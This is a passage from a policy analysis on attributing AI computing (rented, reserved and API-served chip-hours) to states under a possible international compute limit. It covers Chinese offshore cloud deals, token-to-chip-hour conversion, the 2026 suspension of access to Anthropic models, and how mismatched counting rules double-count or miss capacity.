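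| Who can switch it off? | The provider, at short notice | The provider, only for non-payment or serious breach | Contract, laws of the host and owner states |

Idle hours should count toward the customer's state if the hardware is identified and the customer pays for idle time. The provider can't rent those machines to anyone else, and the customer could run a job on them at any time. Counting the chips themselves is a bigger step because it treats the state as if it had the hardware, so it should require most of the other answers to point to ownership too.

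The right to sublet matters because it lets a customer earn money from spare capacity, as an owner would. If the Chinese firm sublets some of its chips to a French company, the hours on those chips should count toward France once the Chinese firm has identified the French one, as with any other reseller. Hours that nobody takes still count toward China.

If a cluster is useful for six years, a one-year reservation covers 17% of its life and a five-year one covers 83%. A seven-year contract is harder to count because it would outlast the chips, and the provider might have to install newer ones partway through. The customer would then have reserved space in a data centre more than any particular hardware, and the customer's entry in H100e would have to rise when the new chips arrived.

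### Charging the reservation or the use

The table shows how four approaches would treat the example cluster. In the third row, the provider borrows back a quarter of the idle hours and rents them to a French firm.

| What the agreement charges | China's entry | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in use | 78.8 million chip-hours | 52.6 million idle, charged to nobody |
| The whole reservation | 131.4 million chip-hours | None |
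| The reservation, less hours rented to others | 118.3 million chip-hours | 13.1 million charged to France |
| The chips themselves | 15,000 H100e installed | Removed from the counts of other states |

The strongest argument for counting only the computing a firm uses is that idle chips don't train anything. If the Chinese firm simply overestimated its needs, counting the whole reservation overstates its computing by 67%. A small country could use up its allowance because one firm made a bad forecast.

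Counting all reserved hours, including idle ones, still seems better, for the same reasons that chip-hours are better than operations. It is easier to verify, and it prevents firms from holding a large cluster in reserve without having it counted. A firm that reserved too much could sublet the surplus or let the provider rent it out, and its state's entry would fall accordingly. The third row is therefore the best version of the rule. Providers could report the idle hours separately, as the FOCUS billing standard already allows.

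One drawback of counting the whole reservation toward a state's total is that the total doesn't reflect how much the chips are used. China's total would be the same whether the firm's chips were busy 60% or 95% of the time. States that set a limit on chip-hours should therefore assume that firms may use all the chip-hours they reserve.

The main argument for charging the chips themselves concerns future years. Suppose the firm signs a five-year contract for the same cluster, starting on 1 December. China's entry for that year is only 11.2 million chip-hours, although the firm has secured about 657 million over the whole contract. The entry would be the same if the firm had rented the chips for December alone. The agreement could include a public list of outstanding reservations, with their sizes and end dates, and still charge the hours only as the provider makes them available. Other states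 would then see how much computing China's firms had reserved.

### Reported deals

Some reservations by Chinese firms are very large. In December 2025, a $1.2 billion deal gave the Chinese technology company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the deal covers about 34,000 H100e. If Tencent has all the chips all year, this comes to about 300 million H100e chip-hours.

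Tan gives the value of the deal but not its length, which someone applying the checklist would need. The price works out to $80,000 per chip, or about $3 per hour for each B200 if the deal lasts three years and $1.50 if it lasts six. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost less than half as much, roughly $35,000 per chip. But B200s are newer than most of the chips in Colossus, and the rental price presumably also covers electricity, the building and staff, so the higher price doesn't necessarily mean that Tencent is paying for the whole value of the machines.

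ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to have a much larger arrangement with the American company Oracle. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, is forecast to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, or around 600,000 H100e. That is about 17 times the size of the Tencent deal and would provide more than 5 billion chip-hours in a full year. If ByteDance reserved the whole cluster and left 10% of it idle, counting reserved hours instead of used hours would add over 500 million chip-hours a year to China's total.

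Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, which probably cover most of the chips' useful life. The contracts would be leases under IFRS 16 if the hardware is identified and the customer controls it. Under the SNA, they could make the customers the economic owners of the hardware, depending on who bears the operating risk.

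Some offshore rentals are smaller. Tan also mentions INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) through an Indonesian data centre. He considers that enough chips to adapt advanced models but far too few to train new ones.

Interest in reservations grew in November 2026, shortly before the new US Commerce rule on remote access. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), citing three people familiar with the matter, reports that Chinese companies were trying to secure Nvidia chips abroad because they expected tighter US restrictions. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, and other companies had contacted data centre operators about reservations. Smaller AI labs were considering similar steps. These discussions and enquiries don't show how much capacity the companies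 reserved.

The rush suggests that if an agreement on computing use exempted existing contracts, firms would sign long reservations in the months before it took effect. The exemption could then last for seven years. The agreement should therefore count all hours from its start date, including those under older contracts. States with many long reservations might need a higher limit in the early years.

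### When the renter can be cut off

The main objection to treating the renter as an owner is that the renter never has possession of the chips. If a Chinese firm rents a cluster in Malaysia from an American provider, Malaysia could cut the power, the provider could close the account, and the US government could order the provider to do so. The firm would keep only the models and data it had already copied. An airline that leases a plane is in a stronger position because it has the plane. When Western leasing companies cancelled their contracts with Russian airlines in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the airlines kept several hundred planes that were already in Russia.

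Under the Commerce rule of November 2026, even a five-year reservation signed in 2025 could end on 17 February 2027 if the data centre has no licence by then. Tan describes an argument that Washington should hold back cloud restrictions as a tool it could use quickly, but only once, if Chinese AI became more threatening.

The accounting tests don't handle blocked access well. If the contract requires the Chinese firm to keep paying even when a government blocks its access, the firm bears more financial risk, so it would be more likely to count as the economic owner under the SNA test, even though it can no longer use the chips. The same problem came up with aircraft. In the IMF paper, the Russian argument for treating airlines as economic owners relies partly on the COVID-19 pandemic, when airlines had to keep paying for planes they couldn't fly. Treating whoever bears this risk as the owner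 may be reasonable for measuring wealth and debt, but a computing agreement should distinguish between chips that a firm leaves idle and chips that someone prevents it from using.

Counting hours as the provider makes them available solves most of this problem. If the Chinese firm's reservation had started in 2026 and the provider cut it off at the end of 17 February 2027, China's entry for 2027 would be 17.3 million chip-hours instead of 131.4 million. The firm would still have used those 17.3 million, so they should count even when a later cut-off is possible. The provider would have to report the date it ended access, and an inspector could check the allocation logs to confirm that the firm's jobs had stopped.

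The objection is much stronger against counting the chips themselves as China's. If relations broke down, Malaysia or the United States would be more likely than China to control the cluster, whatever the contract said. An agreement that moved 15,000 H100e from their counts to China's would be least accurate in a crisis, when states would care most about who had the hardware. The chips should normally stay in the register under the host and owner, with a note of who has reserved them and until when. Colocation, in which a firm installs its own servers in someone else's data centre, comes closest to real ownership. The host state can still seize the machines, but the firm owns them and can sell them or try to move them.

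### Contracts just below the line

Any test with a threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it. If the agreement treated reservations of more than 12 months differently, the Chinese firm could sign for 364 days and renew every year. It could also let the provider swap the machines on paper, so that the contract no longer identified specific hardware, or arrange a token refund for idle hours. Companies already have some room to do this in their accounts. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, notes that a cloud contract may be accounted for as a service, an operating lease or a finance lease, and that companies may have opportunities to structure the terms.

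Reported figures can also lag behind commitments. Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, puts the largest cloud companies' future lease commitments for data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. The credit rating agency will add these commitments to its adjusted measure of the companies' debt only when the leases begin. A list of outstanding computing reservations should include contracts from the day the parties sign them, even if the data centre isn't finished.

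Statisticians have a way to treat repeated short contracts as one long contract. Under the United Nations' draft SNA chapter, a software licence is the user's asset if it lasts more than a year, or if it lasts one year and renews automatically. An agreement could likewise combine a customer's successive contracts for the same cluster, including those signed by other subsidiaries of its parent. If the Chinese group held the chips for 20 of the past 24 months, its contracts would count as one long reservation.

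This would require better records than governments have now. In September 2025 the EU's statistical office surveyed member states about their data on cloud services, and about half replied. According to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, those states had difficulty telling short contracts from long ones. Under a computing agreement, contract dates would have to come directly from providers and be compared with the allocation logs.

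It is safer for the agreement to depend as little as possible on the length of the contract. If it counts every reserved hour the same way, whether the reservation lasts a week or six years, a firm can't lower its state's entry by splitting a long contract into shorter ones. Length would then affect only the list of outstanding reservations and the rare cases in which the agreement counts the chips themselves.

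But a firm could still keep idle hours out of the count by reserving a cluster informally. The Chinese firm could rent the cluster by the hour at $3.33 per chip-hour instead of the usual $3, while the provider promised verbally to keep it free between jobs. The firm would pay the same $263 million for the same 78.8 million hours of use, but the other 52.6 million hours would appear as unrented, and China's entry would fall by 40%. The clues would be the high price and the lack of other customers for a cluster that stood empty 40% of the time. The agreement could treat such a cluster as reserved for that customer unless the provider shows that it offered the idle chips to others at the normal price.

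## Model APIs as indirect use of foreign computing

A firm can also use a foreign data centre without renting or reserving chips, by sending requests to an AI model that another company runs there. It usually does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive answers. The bill lists the number of tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a word, but not the chip-hours used. An agreement has to specify whether the computing behind those tokens counts toward the state of the company that runs the model or the state of its customer.

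### From tokens to chip-hours

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that a developer sets by training. To generate a token, the chips multiply each active parameter by another number and add the result to a running total, so a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose an American developer has a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, that generates a trillion tokens a day for its customers:

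1. Each token takes 2 × 100 billion operations, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
2. A trillion tokens take 2 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. An H100 at 30% utilization averages 297 trillion FLOP/s, or about 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.
4. The developer therefore needs about 7,800 H100e running all day.

This comes to 187,000 chip-hours a day, or 68 million a year. Each chip-hour produces about 5.3 million tokens. A Japanese software company that buys a fifth of the tokens uses nearly 14 million chip-hours a year. To get as many by renting chips, it would need about 1,560 H100s running all year, twice the size threshold in the November 2026 Commerce rule.

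### What the rule of thumb leaves out

The conversion is only a rough guide. All rows of the table use the same model and the same trillion generated tokens a day, but they differ in how the developer or its customers use the model.

| Case | H100e needed |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 7,800 |
| Each new token follows 100,000 tokens of earlier text | 21,000 |
| The model reads ten tokens for each one it generates | 86,000 |
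| The same, but the developer has cached 90% of what the model reads | 16,000 |
| Only 10 billion of the parameters are active | 780 |
| The chips handle one request at a time | 690,000 |

Long contexts add work because the model compares each new token with all the text before it. In a typical design, this takes about 4 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where the width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. A 100-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers and a width of 10,240. With 100,000 tokens of context, the comparison takes 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, more than the calculations that use the model's parameters.

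Reading a customer's text also takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so an estimate based only on output would be far too low for an agent that reads a large body of code to write a few lines. Caching reduces the computing needed because the developer can reuse stored calculations for text that customers send repeatedly.

Batching, or answering many requests together, has an even larger effect. The example model's parameters take up 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the chips must read all of them from memory to generate a token. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits output to about 60,000 tokens per chip-hour when requests are handled one at a time. In a batch, a single reading of the parameters serves all the requests.

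Outsiders often lack the figures for even the basic calculation. Many current models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, published the figures for its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. An auditor who knew only V3's total size would overestimate its operations by a factor of about 18. Developers of closed models generally keep both numbers secret.

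Published conversion rates vary widely as a result. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses a rate of about 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour for large business customers. At that rate, the trillion tokens a day would need 52,000 H100e. The article also estimates that 300 million casual Chinese users, each using about 1,000 tokens a day, need only 1,000 H100e in total, which implies about 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour. Smaller models might explain some of the difference, but the article describes much of the exercise as guesswork.

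The number of chips needed also depends on idle time. ChinaTalk assumes that 55% of the chips deployed for inference are processing requests at any moment, since demand falls at night and developers keep spare capacity for sudden peaks. If the 30% utilization in the example covers only busy chips, the developer would need about 14,200 H100e instead of 7,800.

It would be better to start from the chip-hours the developer actually provisioned for each model and divide them among its customers:

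Customer's chip-hours = model's chip-hours × customer's weighted tokens ÷ all customers' weighted tokens

The weights would reflect that cached text takes less computing to process than new text, and long contexts more than short ones. The developer could keep its model's size secret, and the customers' hours would always add up to a total that an auditor can compare with the cloud bill. The weights would still be the developer's own estimates, so an error in them could assign one customer's hours to another.

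### Intermediate and final use

Economists face a similar problem when they count flour in GDP. Flour that a bakery uses to make bread is intermediate consumption, and the household that buys the bread is the final consumer. The price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour, so statisticians don't add the two sales together.

Carpinelli and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription is final consumption, whereas a carmaker that runs AI on its production line uses computing as an intermediate input. Renting chips to train a new model counts as investment. A foreign firm's use of a data centre in the United States counts as an American export. The American accounts therefore treat it as final demand, even if the firm uses the computing to make something else.

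In the API example, a cloud company sells a chip-hour to the American developer. The developer uses it to answer requests from the Japanese software company, which puts the answers into an accounting program and sells the program to a shop in Germany. Each buyer has some claim to be the user of that single chip-hour.

An agreement has to attribute each hour of computing at one contract in the chain, rather than follow it to the final consumer as GDP does. Following it that far would count a carmaker's computing toward the states where people bought the cars, which has little to do with who controls AI. Nobody has the data to do this either. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no figures on how computing divides between final and intermediate use. They assume that much of it goes to final users because other industries are still at an early stage of adopting AI.

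### Charging the developer, the customer or neither

Suppose half of the developer's tokens go to American customers, a fifth to the Japanese company and the rest to customers in other states. The table gives each state's entry in millions of chip-hours a year.

| Who is charged | United States | Japan | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's state | 68 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| API customer's state | 34 | 14 | 20 | 68 |
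| Both | 102 | 14 | 20 | 136 |

Counting both the developer's rented computing and its customers' API use doubles the total, although the developer has no more chips than before. American customers' use is counted twice for the United States. Officials could easily make this mistake if one group added up cloud bills and another added up API sales.

Attributing the computing to the developer is much simpler than attributing it to the customers, because the developer's cloud bill already lists the hours and nobody has to trace who owns the customers. This approach also fits the last-user rule for resellers, which attributes computing to the last firm that decides what the chips run. The customer writes the requests, but the developer chooses the model, the hardware and how to batch the work.

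"Developer" here has to mean the company that runs the model, which may not be the one that trained it. Carpinelli and colleagues mention licences such as the one that lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models in its own services. Anyone can also run a model if the company that trained it has published the parameters. If an American company serves a Chinese model of this kind on rented chips, the hours should count toward the United States.

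The main drawback is that the United States would use up half of the 68 million chip-hours on work for foreign customers. If it were close to its limit, it might press the developer to cut off those customers first. Japan could get any amount of AI work done abroad and still have an entry of zero. A Japanese company that now rents chips to run its own model could switch to an American API, and its computing would no longer count toward Japan's total.

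Attributing the computing to the customer's state would prevent this and is closer to the idea of counting by user. It would require the same ownership checks as large chip rentals, but for many more customers. However, a few customers may account for most of the use. ChinaTalk cites a 2025 OpenAI report in which about 200 organisations had each used more than a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 had each used more than 10 billion. If every organisation used only the minimum for its group, the 200 would account for 69% of the combined total, and identifying 200 parent companies is manageable.

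A third possibility is to record API use in a memorandum account, a separate table that doesn't count toward states' totals. Governments already report greenhouse gas emissions from international flights and shipping this way, and national climate targets have largely left those emissions out. Similarly, if API use appeared only in the separate table, developers could run very large clusters without using up any state's allowance.

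For now, it is probably best to count API use toward the developer's state and also publish a memorandum table of API use by customers' states. The table would list 14 million chip-hours for Japan, while Japan's official total would include only what its firms rented. If API use grew large compared with rentals, the members could agree to move the biggest customers' hours from the developer's state to the customers' own states. By then, they would also have data on how much the move would change the totals.

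### APIs that are really rentals

Counting API use toward the developer's state would give firms a reason to present a rental as an API. Suppose a Chinese firm uploads its own model to an American cloud platform, which runs it and bills by the token. The firm decides what the chips run, as it would on a rented cluster, so the hours should count toward China. A reasonable test is whether the customer supplied the model, regardless of how the platform bills.

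Computing for customised models is harder to assign to a state. Many developers let a customer adjust an existing model with the customer's own examples, and the resulting model belongs partly to each. The computing used for the adjustment could count toward the customer's state, since the customer chose the data and gets a model suited to its needs. The computing used to answer later requests could count toward the developer's state, unless the customer can take the parameters elsewhere.

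A large API customer may also pay the developer to reserve capacity for it. If the developer sets aside identified machines and the customer pays for them even when they are idle, the machines' hours should count toward the customer's state, as with any dedicated reservation.

### The draft statistical rule for SaaS and PaaS

Statisticians have to decide which country a customer is buying from when several companies supply parts of the same online service. Draft guidance that IMF staff prepared for the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts gives the example of business software from SAP or Oracle, which may run on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines in another country. The customer typically doesn't know about the contracts between these companies, so the draft treats the company the customer contracts with as the trading partner for software and platform services (SaaS and PaaS),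 regardless of who supplies the machines.

In one of the draft's cases, a customer signs with a foreign provider but chooses a data centre in its own country. The draft still treats the purchase as a transaction with a non-resident. If the Japanese company bought tokens from the American developer and the model ran on chips in Tokyo, Japan would still record an import from the United States.

The rule would work well for the memorandum table because both parties to a contract know who the other is, but it doesn't settle which of them the chip-hours should be assigned to. Applied to every contract in the example, it would record one sale from the cloud company to the developer, another to the Japanese company and a third to the German shop. Trade statistics normally include all three because they record payments, but adding up the chip-hours behind those sales would count each hour three times.

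Trade statistics also depend on where a company is resident. If the developer sold its tokens through an Irish subsidiary, Japan would record an import from Ireland, while a use account based on the parent company would still assign the computing to the United States. The treatment of SaaS and PaaS may change. The draft asks governments whether they agree with this treatment, and suggests that later guidance might consider the IaaS provider or the place where the customer's data is stored.

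### Controls on access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted access to AI models by the user's nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

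Anthropic turned off both models for every customer, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

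IAPS considers it unclear whether the restrictions on the two models covered API use, though Anthropic evidently assumed that they did. IAPS describes a letter from the Secretary of Commerce that required a licence to export or transfer the models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users, and it did not create a technical category for models of this kind. It defined the restricted act as sending or taking the model out of the United States "in any manner", but a customer who uses a model over an API receives only its answers, while the parameters stay on the developer's chips.

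*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. It warns that companies might have to block API calls from internal tools and automated agents, as well as direct logins, if foreign employees could reach the model through them. A use account would also have to deal with these layers of software between the model and the person who benefits.

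Still, the episode is limited evidence about whether a use account could assign customers to states. Anthropic had to establish the nationality of individual people immediately, while a use account would need the headquarters of a customer's parent company, perhaps twice a year, and could correct mistakes afterwards. The hardest customers to assign would be those that reach the model through another company's product, because the developer may not know who they are.

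The restrictions left no lasting rule on model access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. In November, according to Morrison Foerster, the Commerce rule on remote access formally removed 4E091, an export classification for AI model parameters that had existed since January 2025. The government had never enforced the classification. Congress could still give BIS clear power over model access if the Remote Access Security Act ends up covering SaaS.

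A very large API customer might count as an indirect user of computing under the November rule, but its use would be hard to compare with the rule's threshold because the customer has no fixed set of chips. To keep 758 H100e busy, it would need to use between 15 billion tokens a day (at ChinaTalk's business rate) and 97 billion (by the rule of thumb).

### Does inference belong under a limit?

Counting the hours spent running existing models may seem unnecessary if states want to limit computing because they fear what new models could do. A hospital that uses an API to summarise patient notes isn't building anything dangerous. Counting its requests could also force a state to choose between useful services and research.

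However, leaving out inference would exclude most of the computing. ChinaTalk estimates that China's inference uses 237,000 H100e running continuously, or about 2.1 billion chip-hours a year, while all its training uses about 298 million. The inference figure includes surveillance and the algorithms that recommend videos and products. Business use of model APIs alone accounts for about 50,000 H100e, or 438 million chip-hours a year. That would be more than training, but the estimate ranges from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e, and at the low end it would be less.

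The same chips can often do both training and inference. ChinaTalk assumes that developers use their training clusters at full capacity for about four months a year and otherwise leave them idle or switch them to inference. An exemption for inference would therefore tempt developers to pass off training as inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its November rule by the risks of both training and running advanced models.

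Running models can itself be a source of power if they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent generates 50 tokens a second around the clock, or 4.3 million a day. The 7,800 H100e in the example could then run about 230,000 agents by the rule of thumb, or 35,000 at ChinaTalk's business rate. A state whose firms used that many agents through a foreign API would gain a large workforce for software or AI research. If the agreement attributed the computing only to the developer, it would count toward another state's total.

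Firms can also use a foreign model to write training data. Suppose the American developer's model generates 10 trillion tokens for a Chinese firm, which uses them to train a 100-billion-parameter model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the chips also work out how to adjust the parameters. That comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. Generating the data took another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.9 million chip-hours, which would count toward the United States. China's entry would therefore include only about 70% of the chip-hours used to produce the new model.

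A smaller set of answers from a strong model may be even more valuable. In distillation, a developer trains its model to imitate another model's outputs, such as worked solutions to difficult problems. Generating a billion tokens of solutions would take about 190 chip-hours by the rule of thumb, or 1,250 at ChinaTalk's business rate. The model that produced them might have taken 70 million chip-hours to train. Counting the 190 hours against the customer's state would hardly discourage distillation, even if the solutions saved the customer years of research. Developers would have to limit distillation by controlling access, for example by checking the identity of customers that request unusually many worked solutions.

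## How differing rules count capacity twice or not at all

A rented chip-hour can involve a host state, an owner state and a renting state. If all states follow the same rule, exactly one of them counts the hour. If each picks its own rule, all three may count it, or none may. No treaty limits AI computing yet, so there are no real cases of such errors, and the examples use imaginary states A, B, C and D.

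### How many states count an hour

Suppose each state chooses one rule and applies it to its whole account. For any rented chip-hour, the number of states that count it is:

Times counted = L + O + U

L is 1 if the host state applies the location rule, O is 1 if the owner state applies the ownership rule, and U is 1 if the renting state applies the use rule. Each is 0 otherwise.

If every state applies the location rule, L is always 1 and O and U are always 0, so the sum is 1. The sum is also 1 if every state applies the ownership rule, or if every state applies the use rule. When a single state is host, owner and renter, it meets the condition of whichever rule it picks, so the sum is again 1 and only cross-border arrangements can cause errors.

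Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, reports an arrangement of this kind. Tencent, a Chinese company, has a five-year lease on about 100,000 advanced chips in several data centres in South-East Asia that belong to the American company Oracle. If all the data centres were in one country, that country, the United States and China could each choose any of the three rules, which makes 27 possible combinations.

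| Times counted | Combinations of rules | Chips in the three accounts together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 300,000 |

Capacity is counted exactly once on average across the 27 combinations. If states chose their rules at random, double counts and gaps would tend to cancel out over many deals, but states have reasons to prefer some rules to others.

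International law does not settle the choice, since host and owner states can both claim jurisdiction over a data centre, as Richardson and colleagues note. The US Commerce rule of November 2026 is based on the renter's parent company, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tracks chips by their physical location.

American states have a similar problem when they tax companies that operate in several states. In *Container Corporation of America v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court required a tax formula to have "internal consistency", meaning that if every jurisdiction applied it, they would together tax no more than all of a company's income. The three rules for chips would all pass this test, but different formulas that pass it can still overlap. The Court let California keep its formula even though most foreign governments used another method and some income could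 therefore be taxed twice. Citing an earlier case, it said that ending all overlap would require a single mandatory method and rules for applying it, and it considered this a job for legislators.

States that all apply the use rule could still count the same chips twice, or not at all, if they identify renters differently. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Chinese company ByteDance rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company. That is about 5,200 H100e, or 46 million chip-hours a year. The contract was with Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. If Singapore identified renters by the contracting party and China by the ultimate parent, both would count the hours. If they swapped tests, neither would. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that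 Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document listed only Spring as a significant customer.

### Two states and 30,000 rented chips

States A and B each host 100,000 H100s, which belong to domestic companies and are rented out all year. A's firms rent 30,000 of the chips in B. Domestic firms use all the other chips in both states.

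| A's rule | B's rule | A's count | B's count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Location | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Use | Use | 130,000 | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Use | Location | 130,000 | 100,000 | 230,000 |
| Location | Use | 100,000 | 70,000 | 170,000 |

In the third row, both states count the 30,000 rented chips. In the fourth, A leaves them out because they are in B, and B leaves them out because A's firms use them. Over a year, the error comes to 263 million chip-hours, or 15% of the actual total.

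With any number of states that apply either the location rule or the use rule, and with all chips rented, the result is:

Reported total = actual total + chips that use-rule states rent in location-rule states − chips that location-rule states rent in use-rule states

Double counting and omissions can cancel out in the total, which hides both. Suppose A counts by use and B by location, and B's firms also rent 30,000 of the chips in A. Each state then reports 100,000 chips. The total of 200,000 is correct, even though both states count the 30,000 chips that A rents in B and neither counts the 30,000 that B rents in A.

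### Which rule a state would choose

Under a limit, each state wants a low count. A is a net renter, so it prefers the location rule, which gives it 100,000 instead of 130,000. B is a net host, so it prefers the use rule, which gives it 70,000 instead of 100,000. Neither state's count depends on the other's rule, so each makes the same choice whatever the other does. Their choices produce the fourth row, where 30,000 chips go uncounted.

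The gap could also grow without limit. If B installed another million chips and rented them all to A's firms, A would still report 100,000 and B 70,000. A cap of 100,000 on each state would restrict only the chips that firms use in their own state.

Three states' choices of rule could also leave capacity uncounted. In the Tencent deal, a host with many foreign customers would favour the use rule. The United States would avoid the ownership rule because its cloud companies own many chips abroad. China would avoid the use rule if its firms rented more computing abroad than foreign firms rented in China. If each state applied the rule it preferred, none would count Tencent's 100,000 chips.

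US corporate taxes provide some evidence that gaps like this can develop. States traditionally divided a company's profit by averaging each state's shares of its property, payroll and sales. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local economies, gives the example of a company with all its property and payroll in two states but only 10% of its sales there. Under this formula, the two states together tax 70% of the profit, and the other 30% goes untaxed unless another state can tax it. If both states switched to counting only sales, they would tax 10%. The institute says this untaxed "nowhere" income grew as states gave more weight to sales. By 2023, almost 30 states used sales alone, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *Corporate Income Apportionment in Oregon* (2023).

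A sales formula resembles the use rule because both depend on where customers are, while property and payroll formulas depend on where production takes place. The sales formula favours firms that produce in a state and sell elsewhere, which probably explains much of its appeal. The comparison is imperfect because a state that wants to attract factories also needs tax revenue, whereas a state under a computing limit has little reason to want a higher count.

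The preferences reverse when states want to look large, for example to impress investors. A would then count by use and B by location, for a total of 230,000. They could do the same in a base year if the agreement set each state's limit at its count for that year. A would get a limit of 130,000 and B a limit of 100,000. If they could change rules afterwards, they could report 100,000 and 70,000, leaving room for 60,000 more chips even though neither had given any up. The agreement should therefore fix the rule before states report their base-year figures.

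### Foreign owners, idle chips, resale and non-members

Suppose a company from C owns the 30,000 chips that A's firms rent in B. If C applies the ownership rule, it adds 30,000 to the total in every row of the table. The highest total rises to 260,000 because A, B and C all count the same chips. The fourth row's total becomes 200,000, which is correct, but only because C counts chips that it neither hosts nor uses. Under a limit, C would probably choose another rule.

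A US rule of January 2025 counted chips by both location and ownership. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that the rule capped most countries' imports of advanced chips at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s each for 2025–2027. These countries could get around the cap by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. Whether a chip in Switzerland counted toward the Swiss cap could therefore depend on who owned it. In May 2025 the government said it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

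The rules also differ on idle chips. An unrented chip has no renting state, so nobody counts it under a shared use rule. If 10,000 of B's chips went unrented all year, the use-rule total would be 190,000, which is correct if the agreement records the other 10,000 as idle. Chips that a customer reserves but leaves unused can still count toward the customer's state.

When computing is resold, more than one state could count as the renter. The Japanese cloud company Datasection supplied Tencent through a third party, according to the technology site Wccftech. Dina reports that Tencent's cloud division might later rent out some of the Oracle capacity. Suppose it sublet 10,000 chips to an Indian firm. If China counted by first buyer and India by last user, both would count the chips, and if they swapped tests, neither would. If the host's and owner's states also counted them, the same chips could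 appear in four accounts. Selling a model's output through an API can add another.

A state outside the agreement reports nothing. If firms from D, a non-member, rent 20,000 chips in B, the use rule assigns those chips to D, which has no limit, while the location rule keeps them in B's count. If A's firms rent chips in D, the use rule assigns them to A, but under the location rule no member counts them. A may still struggle to learn of these rentals, since D has no duty to share its records.

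A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It bans chip sales to non-members. According to its commentary, the ban does not by itself stop non-members from renting chips in member states, though those chips would be monitored. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and lists only the one by Scher and colleagues as restricting cloud access for non-members. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for commitments from every state with large-scale AI computing, because a non-member could rent its computing to a member. It suggests using export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative states.

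### The balancing identity

When all states apply the use rule, each hour on an installed chip must either count toward one state or be idle:

Hours charged to all states + idle hours = installed chips × hours in the period

Idle hours here include time when a chip is unrented or under repair. In the original example, 200,000 chips over 8,760 hours give 1,752 million chip-hours, none of them idle. If A counts by use and B by location, the reported hours total 2,015 million, which is 263 million too many. If they swap rules, the total is 1,489 million, which is 263 million too few. A surplus suggests that states have counted some hours twice or that chips are missing from the register, while a shortfall suggests that some hours went uncounted.

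*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar check for individual data centres, called "compute accounting". The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors verify the entries, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then tries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The missing 263 million chip-hours could cover three runs of 10²⁶ operations, at about 70 million chip-hours each. In this example, even a 4% shortfall would be enough for one such run.

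The identity can hold even when hours are assigned to the wrong state. If A's 263 million rented chip-hours went into C's account, the two sides would still match. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as when A and B rent equal numbers of chips from each other. Inspectors should therefore check each cluster as well as the world total. A provider could also list busy chips as idle, which inspectors might detect from power readings.

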